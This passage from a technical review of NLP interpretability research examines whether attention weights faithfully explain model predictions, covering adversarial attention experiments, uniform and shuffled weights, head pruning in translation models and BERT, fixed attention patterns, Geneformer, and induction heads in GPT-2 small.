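Attention barely helps on SST and the two news datasets. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", dropped the news datasets and kept SST as a borderline case.

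This baseline shows how well a model can do without learned weights, not how much an ordinary model depends on them. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) measured both. On IMDb, training with uniform weights lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, but imposing uniform weights on a model that had learned its own lowered it by 6.3. In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Šnajder (2020) imposed uniform weights on trained 20 Newsgroups models, and F1 fell by 9.8 points, whereas Wiegreffe and Pinter's retrained model had lost only 0.8. So a model can come to rely on its attention weights even when the task doesn't require them.

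Vashishth and colleagues also argued that the debate had concentrated on the wrong tasks. They compared single-text classification with tasks that involve two texts, such as inference, question answering and translation. They measured translation with BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations from 0 to 100.

| Task | Normal score | Change when trained with uniform weights | Change when uniform weights are imposed later |
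|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, accuracy | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 |
| AG News, accuracy | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| SNLI, accuracy | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 |
| CNN questions, accuracy | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 |
| Multi30k translation, BLEU | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 |

Their explanation is that attention over a single text works as a gate. Each word's score depends only on its own vector and fixed parameters, so the layer lets more or less of each vector through. They infer that the weights don't reflect the model's reasoning. That doesn't follow, because a gate that blocks a word's vector can change the output as much as any other component can.

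The large losses on two-text tasks also have a simpler cause. The classifier in the SNLI model receives only a weighted sum of vectors from the premise, so the other sentence can influence the answer only by changing the attention weights. Uniform weights remove all information about that other sentence, and accuracy falls to 33.9%, about the same as guessing among three labels. This shows that the model needs its attention layer, but not that the premise words with the highest weights are responsible for the answer. The correlations Jain and Wallace found between attention weights and gradients were no better on SNLI, CNN and bAbI than on most single-text tasks.

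Vashishth and colleagues also asked annotators whether the three highest-weighted words were relevant to the prediction. With the original weights, the annotators said yes for 84% of IMDb reviews and 98.5% of bAbI questions. Shuffling the weights reduced accuracy from 91% to 84% on IMDb and from 98% to 24% on bAbI. The annotators' answers measure plausibility. The fall in accuracy is better evidence of what the model depends on, although shuffling again tests the weights as a whole.

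### Other random seeds and a simpler model

To measure how much attention weights normally vary, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. The weights hardly changed between models on SST, but they varied widely on discharge summaries without a diabetes diagnosis. This makes the extreme adversarial weights for those summaries less surprising.

That comparison doesn't clearly favour attention, though. If two training runs produce similar predictions and different heatmaps, each heatmap can still be faithful to its own model, but neither shows which words matter for the task in general.

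For the next test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the weights to a simpler network that processes each word without information from its neighbours. They fixed the weights for each text during training and testing. The table shows the F1 scores, and the last row gives the score for the adversary's weights from their final test.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
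| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed better with the ordinary LSTM's weights than with the ones it learned itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that the LSTM's weights are not arbitrary and capture a kind of word importance that doesn't depend on the model.

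That result is good evidence that attention tends to find words that predict the label, but weaker evidence of faithfulness. A faithful explanation has to depend on what the LSTM does, and the weights could highlight informative words while the LSTM bases its decision on something else. The LSTM has also read the whole text before it computes the weights, so the weights can pass on information about context that the simple network lacks.

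### An adversary trained on the whole dataset

The last test meets the demand for a complete rival model. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a new model $a$ to imitate the predictions of the original model $b$ while attending to different words. For each text $i$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}^{(i)} = \text{TVD}\big(\hat y_a^{(i)}, \hat y_b^{(i)}\big) - \lambda\, \text{KL}\big(\alpha_a^{(i)} \,\|\, \alpha_b^{(i)}\big)$$

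Training lowers the loss by keeping the predictions close (the first term) and pushing the attention weights apart (the second). A larger λ puts more emphasis on the second term. Unlike the search, which handles one text at a time, training has to find a single set of parameters that works for every text.

Wiegreffe and Pinter report the adversaries with the highest F1 among those whose attention weights had an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of more than 0.4 from the original weights. The maximum possible divergence is 0.69.

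| Dataset | Original F1 | Adversary F1 | TVD between predictions | JSD between weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

So whole models can attend quite differently and predict just as well. On IMDb, a model trained only to imitate the original had a TVD of 0.011 and a JSD of 0.043. Raising the JSD to 0.405 increased the TVD by just 0.003. Raising it to 0.691 changed the predictions more, with a TVD of 0.038 and an F1 of 0.888. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that this pattern, which appears on most of the datasets, supports the claim that attention is easy to manipulate. They add that Jain and Wallace's search makes manipulation look considerably easier than it is, since the search found weights that were more extreme but changed the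 predictions less than those of any trained adversary.

Their example is a review that begins "brilliant and moving performances". The search run on that one text put all the attention on a single arbitrary word. The trained adversary still gave several words attention weights above 0.1.

Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the simple network weights from more extreme adversaries than those in the table above, all with λ set to 0.001. The IMDb adversary itself had an F1 of 0.905, but the simple network reached only 0.700 with that adversary's weights. Labelling every review positive would score about 0.67. On SST, the simple network did even worse than that.

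The results on the other two datasets are less clear. The Diabetes adversary's own score had already fallen to 0.690, so its weights came from a worse model. They still helped the simple network more than uniform weights did. On Anemia, the adversary's weights worked as well as the ordinary ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter suggest that a few words reveal the diagnosis in positive cases, which makes useful weights hard to replace. The Anemia adversary also stayed closer to the original, with a JSD of about 0.58.

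The poor results on SST and IMDb are probably due to the LSTM mixing information between words. An adversary can attend to "was" and still make the right prediction if the vector at "was" contains information from "waste". In the simple network, that vector contains only "was". The test therefore suggests that ordinary training tends to put attention on words that are informative by themselves, even though the architecture doesn't require it. But the IMDb adversary still classifies accurately, so a user couldn't tell from its accuracy that its heatmap is misleading. As Bastings and Filippova note, Pruthi and colleagues (2020) showed that developers can train models to give little attention to words the models still rely on.

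Tutek and Šnajder raised two objections to the test. An adversary that has to copy the original model's mistakes may rely on the same patterns, so the method could miss alternatives that training on the true labels would find. And a high JSD doesn't show whether the new weights highlight irrelevant words or a different set of relevant ones. Requiring the same predictions is hard to avoid, since a rival explanation has to explain the same behaviour. The ambiguity of the JSD is a real problem, and the simple network addresses it only indirectly.

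In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) repeated the training on seven classification datasets. Their AG News adversary had an accuracy of 0.96 and a JSD of 0.664, but the method failed to produce different attention weights on question answering and inference. That fits the view that attention is less flexible when it carries information between two texts, although an adversary that this method didn't find might still exist.

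Wen and colleagues also measured how much information the vectors at each attention rank carry about the model's output. In BiLSTMs with standard attention, higher-ranked vectors generally carried more. This was almost equally true of the adversarial models, which they take as a sign that attention is robust. But the ordinary and adversarial models both pass this test even though their heatmaps highlight different words. More likely, training moves the useful information to whichever positions the model attends to, so the test can't show which words the information came from.

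### Keeping each vector close to its word

If mixing in the encoder causes the trouble, developers could train the encoder to mix less. Tutek and Šnajder point out that a classifier has no reason to preserve a word's identity in its vector, as long as the final label is right. They added a penalty on the distance between each word's input vector $e_t$ and its vector $h_t$ after the encoder:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tying}} = \frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \|h_t - e_t\|^2$$

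Here $T$ is the number of words and δ sets the strength of the penalty. They then replaced the trained model's attention weights with uniform or shuffled ones. The table gives F1 on a scale of 0 to 100 and the change after each replacement.

| Dataset | Ordinary model | Uniform | Shuffled | Tied model | Uniform | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 | −2.8 | −5.0 | 83.5 | −7.0 | −18.0 |
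| AG News | 95.9 | −2.3 | −3.9 | 95.0 | −3.3 | −14.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 | −9.8 | −14.1 | 91.4 | −39.7 | −43.2 |
| IMDb | 88.3 | −10.0 | −13.4 | 87.1 | −56.2 | −43.3 |
| Anemia | 92.4 | −21.6 | −22.4 | 91.3 | −31.4 | −27.6 |

The tied models performed about as well as the ordinary ones but depended much more on their attention weights. To see why, Tutek and Šnajder passed each word's vector through the output layer by itself. In the ordinary AG News model, single words gave an average prediction probability of 0.887, so almost any word's vector was enough for a confident answer and the weighting hardly mattered. Tying reduced the average to 0.615, because the vectors of neutral words no longer favoured either label as strongly.

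F1 falls to 0 if a model stops predicting the positive label, even if it still gets every negative case right. Some of the 56-point drop in F1 on IMDb could therefore come from a general shift towards negative predictions.

Dependence on the weights also isn't the same as faithfulness, because a model could be just as sensitive to the weights on irrelevant words. Tutek and Šnajder define relevant words by human judgement, which brings their idea of a faithful explanation closer to a plausible one. The benefit of tying may also not extend to deeper networks. With three LSTM layers instead of one, uniform weights lowered the tied IMDb model's score by only 7.6 points. Even if tying makes a new classifier easier to explain, it doesn't make the heatmaps of existing classifiers any less doubtful.

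### Differences that cannot affect the output

Some of the disagreement between heatmaps has no effect on the model at all. Brunner and colleagues write a head's output at one position as $aT$, where $a$ is the row of attention weights and each row of the matrix $T$ is a value vector after multiplication by the output matrix. Adding a change $\tilde a$ leaves the output the same whenever

$$\tilde a\, T = 0, \qquad \text{because } (a + \tilde a)\,T = aT$$

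The changes that satisfy this equation form the null space of $T$, which grows once a text has more tokens than a value vector has entries.

Brunner and colleagues compute effective attention by subtracting the part of $a$ that lies in this null space. In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher propose a variant called efficient attention, which subtracts only as much of that part as can be removed without changing the sum of the weights. An example with three tokens, whose values are the single numbers 2, 1 and 0, shows the difference.

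| Version | Weight on 2 | Weight on 1 | Weight on 0 | Sum of weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.900 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 1 | 1.85 |
| Effective | 0.740 | 0.370 | 0 | 1.11 | 1.85 |
| Efficient | 0.758 | 0.333 | −0.092 | 1 | 1.85 |

All three versions give the same output. Naim and Asher's proof that efficient attention is always a probability distribution is wrong, as the negative weight in the example shows. Both corrections also raise the middle token's weight from the model's 0.05 to at least 0.33. Each correction uses a mathematical rule to choose one of many sets of weights that give the same output, and that rule need not reflect importance.

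The corrections are still useful for spotting attention that has no effect. If a token's value vector is zero, effective attention removes its weight. In BERT, Brunner and colleagues found that the middle layers' strong attention to the separator token, which marks the end of a sentence, disappeared after the correction. The original and effective weights were identical for texts with fewer than 64 tokens, but on longer texts their correlation fell as length increased. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* suggests choosing the vector size based on the text length for which the weights should be unique.

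None of this explains most of the adversarial results on short texts. In Wen and colleagues' BiLSTMs, each word's vector has 256 entries, and the average text in SST, AG News or IMDb has fewer tokens than that. In such cases, the weighted sum will usually determine the weights uniquely. Different weights can still give the same prediction, because the output layer reduces the sum to one number. In the earlier example "a total waste", the two sets of weights gave different sums with the same logit, and efficient attention would leave both sets unchanged.

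The original and adversarial weights have clearly different efficient attention, although Naim and Asher claim it is practically the same. By one measure in their appendix, the distance between the two ranges from 0.15 on AG News to 0.70 on 20 Newsgroups. There is no reason to expect them to match, because retraining the adversary also changes the word vectors.

### What counts as an explanation?

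The two sides also use "explanation" differently. If it means a plausible account, Wiegreffe and Pinter argue, it doesn't matter that other accounts exist, and people have to judge whether the account is any good. If it means an account of which words were responsible for the prediction, the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that Jain and Wallace's requirement makes sense. When a model can produce very different weights for the same prediction, people can't understand it from attention alone. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that, given their results, anyone who expects attention to provide the one true, faithful interpretation should be cautious.

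Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) use the philosophy of science to reach a more sweeping conclusion in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*. They apply James Woodward's interventionist theory, which requires a causal explanation to show how the outcome would have differed if the cause had been different. Evidence for such an explanation comes from surgical interventions, which change one variable while holding other relevant causes fixed.

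Grimsley and colleagues argue that attention cannot provide a causal explanation at all. The weights depend on earlier layers, and the trained parts of the network depend on one another, so changing the weights alone breaks those connections.

This is too strict a requirement for an intervention. In the classifiers, a researcher can overwrite the attention weights without changing the word vectors or the output layer's parameters, so the change affects the prediction only through the weighted sum. The procedure deliberately breaks the link from earlier layers to the weights so that those layers no longer influence both the weights and the prediction. *CRAFT* (2026), which studies errors in medical image models, relies on the same standard principle that setting an internal variable cuts off its incoming causes and preserves the computations that follow.

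Grimsley and colleagues also say that a variable resists surgical intervention if it affects the outcome only through other variables, because holding those fixed would block the effect. But that would rule out most ordinary causes. For example, a light switch controls a lamp through the current in a wire, and we don't hold the current constant when we test the switch.

Later experiments show that such interventions are possible. *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images, including some that first go through intermediate steps of visual reasoning. The experiment removed those steps and changed only how the model distributed its attention over the image when answering, keeping the total attention to the image fixed. As a control, it used equally concentrated attention on random locations. Changing the distribution affected the answers, so attention was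 a cause. It was only part of the cause, because even ideal attention recovered just 49% to 60% of the cases that the intermediate steps had helped the model get right.

A narrower version of the objection still holds. An intervention on attention tests the vectors that the layer receives, which may contain information from many words. It can also impose weights that the model would never produce, as Wiegreffe and Pinter said. Even a clean intervention may not reveal what a component does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) gives an example from zebra finches. Briefly silencing one brain region disrupts their singing, but the birds recover after permanent damage to that region. The effect of an intervention therefore depends partly on how the rest of the system responds.

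Grimsley and colleagues recommend that researchers look for other kinds of explanation, including mathematical ones. For example, the layout of Königsberg's seven bridges explains why no walk could cross each of them exactly once. Brunner and colleagues' proof similarly explains why different attention weights can give the same output. A heatmap of one review doesn't provide this kind of explanation, so the recommendation doesn't justify the usual use of attention.

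### Why not use a saliency method?

Bastings and Filippova avoid most of the dispute by asking what the explanation is for. In the papers they discuss, the aim is usually to find the input words that mattered most to a prediction, and the implied user is a developer who needs a faithful answer. Researchers designed saliency methods for this purpose, so Bastings and Filippova see no reason to use attention instead.

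Leave-one-out scores and gradients are both examples. A common refinement multiplies the gradient of the output $f_c$ for label $c$ by the word's input vector $x_i$:

$$\text{saliency}_i = \nabla_{x_i} f_c(x_{1:n}) \cdot x_i$$

The gradient alone measures sensitivity, while the product estimates how much the word contributed and can be negative if the word counts against the label. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one, because the gradient at the real input can be close to zero when the model is confident.

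Saliency methods usually cover the whole path from the input words to the prediction, which attention weights do not. Attention also has little advantage in convenience, since gradients take one line of code in common software and only one additional backward pass through the network. Bastings and Filippova also cite a translation study in which saliency methods matched words with their translations better than attention did. This result weakens the case for reading attention heatmaps as explanations, even on tasks that depend heavily on attention.

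The argument shows that saliency methods are designed to measure the right thing, but not that they measure it accurately. Neely and colleagues found that attribution methods often give conflicting results, so a developer still has to choose one and test it. Bastings and Filippova don't endorse a particular method, and they acknowledge several weaknesses. Erasing a word can produce an input unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change even if the word wasn't important. A single score per word also can't show how words interact.

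Their criticism applies to the importance claim. They consider it reasonable to study what attention does inside a model, and they point to research that identifies distinct functions for different transformer heads. A heatmap may also be useful in other ways, such as helping people finish a task faster. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes doubts about heatmaps as a major reason researchers began to intervene on the heads themselves.

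## Removing heads and fixing their patterns in translation models and BERT

The classifier experiments tested whether the weights on individual words explain a prediction. Each head in a transformer has its own attention weights, so there is no single set to test that way. In 2019, two groups working on machine translation tested how much worse a model gets without a given head. This is relevant to the mechanism claim because a head's attention pattern can affect the output only through that head.

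Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, gave each head a gate. A layer normally adds up the outputs of its $H$ heads, and they multiplied each output by a gate $\xi_h$ first:

$$\text{layer output}_i = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \xi_h\, \text{output}^{(h)}_i, \qquad \xi_h \in \{0, 1\}$$

The model runs as usual when every gate is 1. Setting one gate to 0 ablates that head. Michel and colleagues set gates to 0 only after training and didn't retrain the model, so the change in its score reflects how the trained model uses the head.

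### Removing one head, or all but one

The tests used two models that are now old and small. One was the large version of the original 2017 transformer, trained to translate English into French. Its encoder reads the English sentence and its decoder writes the French one. It has attention within the English sentence, within the French text written so far, and from the French text to the English sentence. Each of these three kinds has six layers of 16 heads. The other was BERT, with 144 heads, trained further on natural language inference.

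The translation model had a BLEU score of 36.05. Removing the 96 encoder heads one at a time changed the score by between −0.53 and +0.24. Only eight of the changes were statistically significant, and four of those were improvements. Removing a single head from BERT also made little difference in most cases. Michel and colleagues concluded that most heads are redundant "given the rest of the model". That condition is important because each test left all the other heads in place.

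*Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) also tests removing all but one head from a layer while leaving the other layers intact. In BERT, the largest loss was 0.96 percentage points of accuracy, and no layer showed a significant change. In the translation model, the removal also did little harm in most layers. But a NeurIPS referee called this an "oracle" result, meaning that the test scores themselves were used to choose the best head. To answer the objection, the paper's appendix chooses each head on one set of texts and tests it on another. The table gives the resulting change in BLEU.

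| Layer | Within the English sentence | From French to English | Within the French text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.96 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 2 | −0.57 | 0.09 | −0.13 |
| 3 | −0.45 | −0.42 | 0.00 |
| 4 | −0.30 | −0.60 | −0.31 |
| 5 | −0.32 | −2.75 | −0.66 |
| 6 | −0.67 | −18.89 | −0.03 |

Half of the 18 layers now show a significant loss, usually of less than one point. The exception is the last layer of attention from the French text to the English sentence, where one head can't replace all sixteen.

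### Idle heads and redundant heads

Removing heads from the whole model at once gave a different picture. There are far too many combinations to try, so Michel and colleagues ranked the heads by how sensitive the model's loss $\mathcal{L}$ (its error on the training task) is to each gate:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h} \right|$$

Taking the absolute value keeps texts where the head helps from cancelling out texts where it hurts. The pruning removed 10% of the heads at a time, starting with the lowest-ranked. The translation model could lose 20% of its heads and BERT 40% without noticeable harm, but performance dropped sharply beyond that. On three other tasks, BERT could lose 50% to 60%.

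So heads that hardly matter one at a time can matter a lot together. Suppose two heads both pass on whether a noun is plural, and later layers need this information from only one of them. Another two heads do nothing useful. Removing any one of the four hardly matters, but removing the first two together loses the information.

| Accuracy | Both heads on | First head off | Second head off | Both off |
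|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant pair | 90% | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| Idle pair | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Removing one head at a time can't distinguish the two pairs. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* points out that such redundancy undermines the independence assumption behind many faithfulness tests. The sensitivity score also misses redundancy, because when both redundant heads are on, a small change to either gate makes no difference. Both heads therefore rank low and may be removed together. Still, Michel and colleagues got better results with this score than by ranking heads by the measured effect of removing each one, which suggests that the effects of single removals are poor predictors of the effects of joint removals.

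However, the sharp drop isn't a clean measure of redundancy. Later layers may fail not only because they lack information, but also because so many zeros give them inputs unlike those they were trained on. Letting the network adjust while it loses heads is one way to separate the two explanations.

### Classifying heads by their patterns

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) removed heads from smaller translation models and also checked what the remaining heads attend to. The models translated English into Russian, German or French and had 48 heads in the encoder. The researchers first estimated each head's importance with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the logit of the model's top prediction, divides it among the neurons in the layer below in proportion to their contributions, and repeats this layer by layer. In every layer,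 a few heads scored far higher than the rest.

Voita and colleagues looked at the attention patterns of the high-ranking heads and defined three types:

- A positional head gives its highest weight to the same relative position, in practice the previous or next token, at least 90% of the time.
- A syntactic head gives its highest weight to a grammatically related word, such as a verb's object, at least 10% more accurately than a rule that always picks the most common relative position for that relation.
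- A rare-word head points to the least frequent tokens in the sentence.

A head that always looks one step back, like head 4.11 in GPT-2 small, can score well on grammar without being sensitive to it. The second definition guards against this mistake by comparing each head with a positional rule. Some heads clearly beat the rule. In the model trained on English and Russian film subtitles, one head attended from an object to its verb 84% of the time, compared with 46% for the rule. For adjectives and their nouns, the best head scored 81% and the rule 80%, so that score isn't evidence that the head is sensitive to grammar.

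Every model had one rare-word head, in the first layer. In the subtitle model, it pointed to the rarest token in 66% of the sentences that contained a reasonably uncommon word. Most other important heads put a large weight on a single token, but this head was the most important in its layer even though its attention was spread out. A head can therefore be important without producing a sharp heatmap.

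### Learning which heads to keep

Instead of removing heads by hand, Voita and colleagues made the gates part of training. Ideally, training would penalise the number of open gates, but that number jumps from one whole value to the next and has no useful gradient. They therefore made each gate $g_i$ random, with a value between 0 and 1 and a trainable probability of being exactly 0. The penalty is the expected number of open gates:

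$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_{i} \big(1 - P(g_i = 0)\big)$$

A larger λ closes more gates. Training started from the already trained model and updated the encoder along with its gates. The decoder stayed fixed so it couldn't compensate for the missing encoder heads. By the end, nearly every gate was fully open or fully closed.

On the general English–Russian data, the encoder could be cut from 48 heads to 10 and stay within 0.15 BLEU of the full model. On subtitles, which have much shorter sentences, it could be cut to four heads and lost 0.25 BLEU. Heads with positional and syntactic functions were removed last. With 17 heads left, the subtitle model still had all the functions that Voita and colleagues had identified.

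The results fit the mechanism claim, but they come from a retrained encoder. As the number of heads fell, functions moved between heads and some positional heads also began to track grammar, so a surviving syntactic head may have acquired its function during pruning. Voita and colleagues had also looked for functions mainly among heads that already ranked as important, so part of the link between importance and a recognisable pattern is due to that selection.

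Far more heads appear unnecessary when the model is retrained after their removal. When Michel and colleagues removed 80% of the encoder heads from their model without retraining, BLEU fell from 36 to around 30. Voita and colleagues removed about the same share but let the encoder adapt through retraining, and lost only 0.15 BLEU. The models and languages differ, but the gap is large. Removing heads without retraining measures how much the original model depends on them, while retraining after removal measures how few heads the task requires.

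Voita and colleagues also pruned all three kinds of attention together and compared each pruned model with one of the same shape trained from scratch. The full English–Russian model had 144 heads and a BLEU score of 29.6. The table shows how far the smaller models' scores were from that.

| Heads left in the whole model | Difference after pruning | Difference when trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
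| 75 | +0.02 | −0.13 |
| 58 | −0.24 | −0.65 |
| 36 | −0.54 | −1.04 |
| 26 | −0.70 | −1.19 |

The small models always did worse when they were trained with few heads from the start, so heads that a finished model can do without may have helped it learn. Michel and colleagues also found, in a smaller German–English model, that the loss in BLEU during the first two passes through the training data was proportional to the share of heads removed. From the tenth pass on, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85% to 90% of the score.

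### Keeping the head and fixing its pattern

Because ablation removes a head's weights and values together, a large effect doesn't show that the weights on a particular text mattered. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, separated the two by keeping the head and replacing its pattern with a constant one. For each head $h$, they averaged the attention patterns $A^h(e)$ over all the texts $e$ in a collection $D$, and used the average for every input:

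$$C^h = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{e \in D} A^h(e)$$

In the earlier example "The soup burned", the weights 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 gave the sum (0.16, 1.07). If we replace them with the head's average weights for the three positions, say 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the sum becomes (0.34, 1.50), which still contains plenty of information from "soup". Zeroing the head would give (0, 0). With the fixed weights, the value vectors still depend on the text and the head still mixes information between positions, but it can no longer adjust the mixture to the input.

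Hassid and colleagues tested BERT and two of its successors, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, in two sizes each. They froze each model and trained a small classifier on its internal vectors, once with the normal attention patterns and once with constant ones. Replacing every pattern lowered scores by an average of 8%, but replacing half of them usually made little difference. Models that performed better with their normal patterns lost more when those patterns were replaced.

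For RoBERTa, they also set all the heads to zero, which allows a direct comparison.

| Task | Normal patterns | Constant patterns | Heads set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Detecting paraphrases (MRPC) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Inference (MNLI) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Finding names (NER) | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
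| Labelling parts of speech (POS) | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

On finding names, zeroing the heads lowers performance by 0.35, but fixing their patterns lowers it by only 0.03, so the heads are essential while the text-specific part of their patterns is nearly irrelevant. On inference, zeroing the heads lowers performance by 0.12 and fixing their patterns lowers it by 0.09, so most of what the heads contribute there depends on adapting to the text.

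The constant patterns work as well as they do because many heads attend by position anyway. In about 90% of the averaged patterns, each token attended mostly to itself or its neighbours, and about 40% of the heads put most of their weight on special marker tokens. These positional patterns still mattered, since the score for finding names fell to 0.55 when Hassid and colleagues made every token attend only to itself. The experiment shows that a head's usual pattern is enough on some tasks, and on those tasks the details of a heatmap for one particular text explain little.

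Retraining the classifier limits the conclusion further, because the classifier can adapt to the altered vectors. The scores therefore measure how much useful information is left in the vectors, and the original model might still have behaved quite differently. When Hassid and colleagues had the models predict hidden words, the task most of them were originally trained on, performance dropped more. They suggest that the models are too specialised in that task to adapt to the change, and cite as evidence the much smaller drop for ELECTRA, which was trained on a different task. But ELECTRA was already much worse at predicting hidden words, so its performance had less room to drop.

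### Losses that an average hides

The loss averaged 8% but varied widely between tasks. RoBERTa lost a third of its score on judging grammar and nothing on labelling parts of speech. The scores also aren't directly comparable, because guessing earns 0 on the grammar measure but about 0.5 on sentiment. RoBERTa's loss on sentiment is 4% of its full score but about 10% of its margin over guessing. On paraphrases, some models with constant patterns did little better than always giving the more common answer, so a small drop there can mean that a model lost almost all of its advantage over that baseline.

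The same thing can happen within one task. Suppose only one head handles a construction found in 1% of the test sentences, and the model gets half of those sentences wrong without that head. Overall accuracy falls by just 0.5 points. BERT lost more than that, 0.96 points, when Michel and colleagues reduced one of its layers to a single head, and the change wasn't significant. So a general test can fail to show that a head is essential for a small share of sentences.

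Michel and colleagues partly checked for this by repeating the single-head removals on different kinds of text. The effects on the two sets had a correlation above 0.5, so the heads that matter most tend to be the same, but some heads may still matter on only one set. The score may also stay unchanged because later layers make up for the missing head, or because a coding error left the head running.

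### An unchanged score in a model of cells

In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) combined head removal with fixed patterns in single-cell biology. Geneformer is a transformer trained on gene activity in individual cells, with genes as its tokens. Biologists hope to learn from its attention weights which genes regulate which others. Kendiukhov used the weights between a gene and all the others to predict which genes would change in activity after an experiment suppressed that gene.

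The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen affected gene gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unaffected one. Guessing gives 0.5, and Geneformer's attention gave 0.704. Kendiukhov then ranked all 324 heads by how well their attention matched a database of known regulatory links, and zeroed the highest-ranked ones. AUROC was 0.704 without the top five, 0.703 without the top 20 and 0.701 without the top 50, and none of these changes was significant. When every gene got the same weight in the top ten heads, AUROC was 0.703.

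Kendiukhov concludes that the information is spread redundantly across the network. He also concludes that the supposedly regulatory heads matter less than random ones, because zeroing 20 random heads lowered AUROC to 0.697. But zeroing 50 random heads had almost no effect. If random heads mattered more, removing more of them should have done more damage.

A bigger problem is that the AUROC scores a ranking of genes taken from the attention weights, not the model's own output. The baseline of 0.704 is also exactly the figure for attention in layer 13. If all the scores came from that layer, changes to later layers couldn't have affected them, whatever those layers do. This would explain why zeroing every head in layer 14 left the score unchanged. It could also explain the odd result for random heads, because the heads that best match the database are probably concentrated in late layers,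 while random ones come from all layers.

Making the attention weights uniform in the top-ranked heads shifted Geneformer's output 23 times as far as doing the same to random heads. So although the steady AUROC is weak evidence that these heads are redundant, it is not evidence that they have no effect. The case against reading gene regulation from Geneformer's attention is based on a simpler comparison, in which ranking genes by how much their activity normally varies between cells, without using the model, gives an AUROC of 0.88.

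## Induction heads and the copying of repeated text in GPT-2 small

The removal experiments on translation models and BERT measured how much a model depends on its heads, but nobody could say precisely what most of those heads computed. Induction heads are an exception. Researchers can describe step by step what an induction head should do, so they can check whether the heads that do it are also the ones whose removal does the most damage.

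### How two heads continue a repeated text

When a text reads "red lamp blue cup red", a language model will often raise the probability that "lamp" comes next, because "lamp" followed "red" earlier. In small transformers, two attention heads in different layers together produce this effect.

A previous-token head in an early layer attends from each position to the one before it and adds information about that earlier token to the residual stream. If the text contains "red lamp" and later ends with "red", the vector at "lamp" then also encodes that "red" came before it. In a later layer, the induction head's query at the final "red" matches keys that encode "red" as the preceding token, so the head attends to "lamp". Its value and output matrices then raise the logit of "lamp".

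| Position | Token | Information from the previous-token head | Induction head's attention from position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | none | low |
| 2 | lamp | "red" came before | high |
| 3 | blue | "lamp" came before | low |
| 4 | cup | "blue" came before | low |
| 5 | red | "cup" came before | low |

Let $e_{\text{red}}$ and $e_{\text{lamp}}$ be the vectors for the two tokens, and let $P$ be the product of the previous-token head's value and output matrices. If that head puts all its weight on the previous position, the vector at "lamp" becomes $e_{\text{lamp}} + e_{\text{red}}P$. The induction head's score for "lamp" then includes the term

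$$(e_{\text{red}} W_Q) \cdot (e_{\text{red}} P\, W_K)$$

Training can make this term large whenever the same token appears on both sides, whichever token it is. One head can't do this alone, because the vector at "lamp" contains no information about "red" until an earlier head adds it.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). With random tokens, the model can't rely on knowing which words usually go together.

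*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) reports this test on GPT-2 small, using 100 random tokens repeated once. An induction head's heatmap for such a text has a line 99 steps below the main diagonal, but only in the second half of the text. Heads 4.11 and 2.2 had the highest previous-token scores. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five with the highest induction scores and among the 20 that contributed most to the correct next token.

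Induction heads in GPT-2 may also work in a second way. Olsson and colleagues saw signs that an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and that the induction head then attends one position further along. This would act through the induction head's query instead of its keys. *Interpretability in the Wild* looked for this in sentences with a repeated name and found no significant effect through the queries, but heads 4.11 and 2.2 clearly affected the keys.

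### Do induction heads drive in-context learning?

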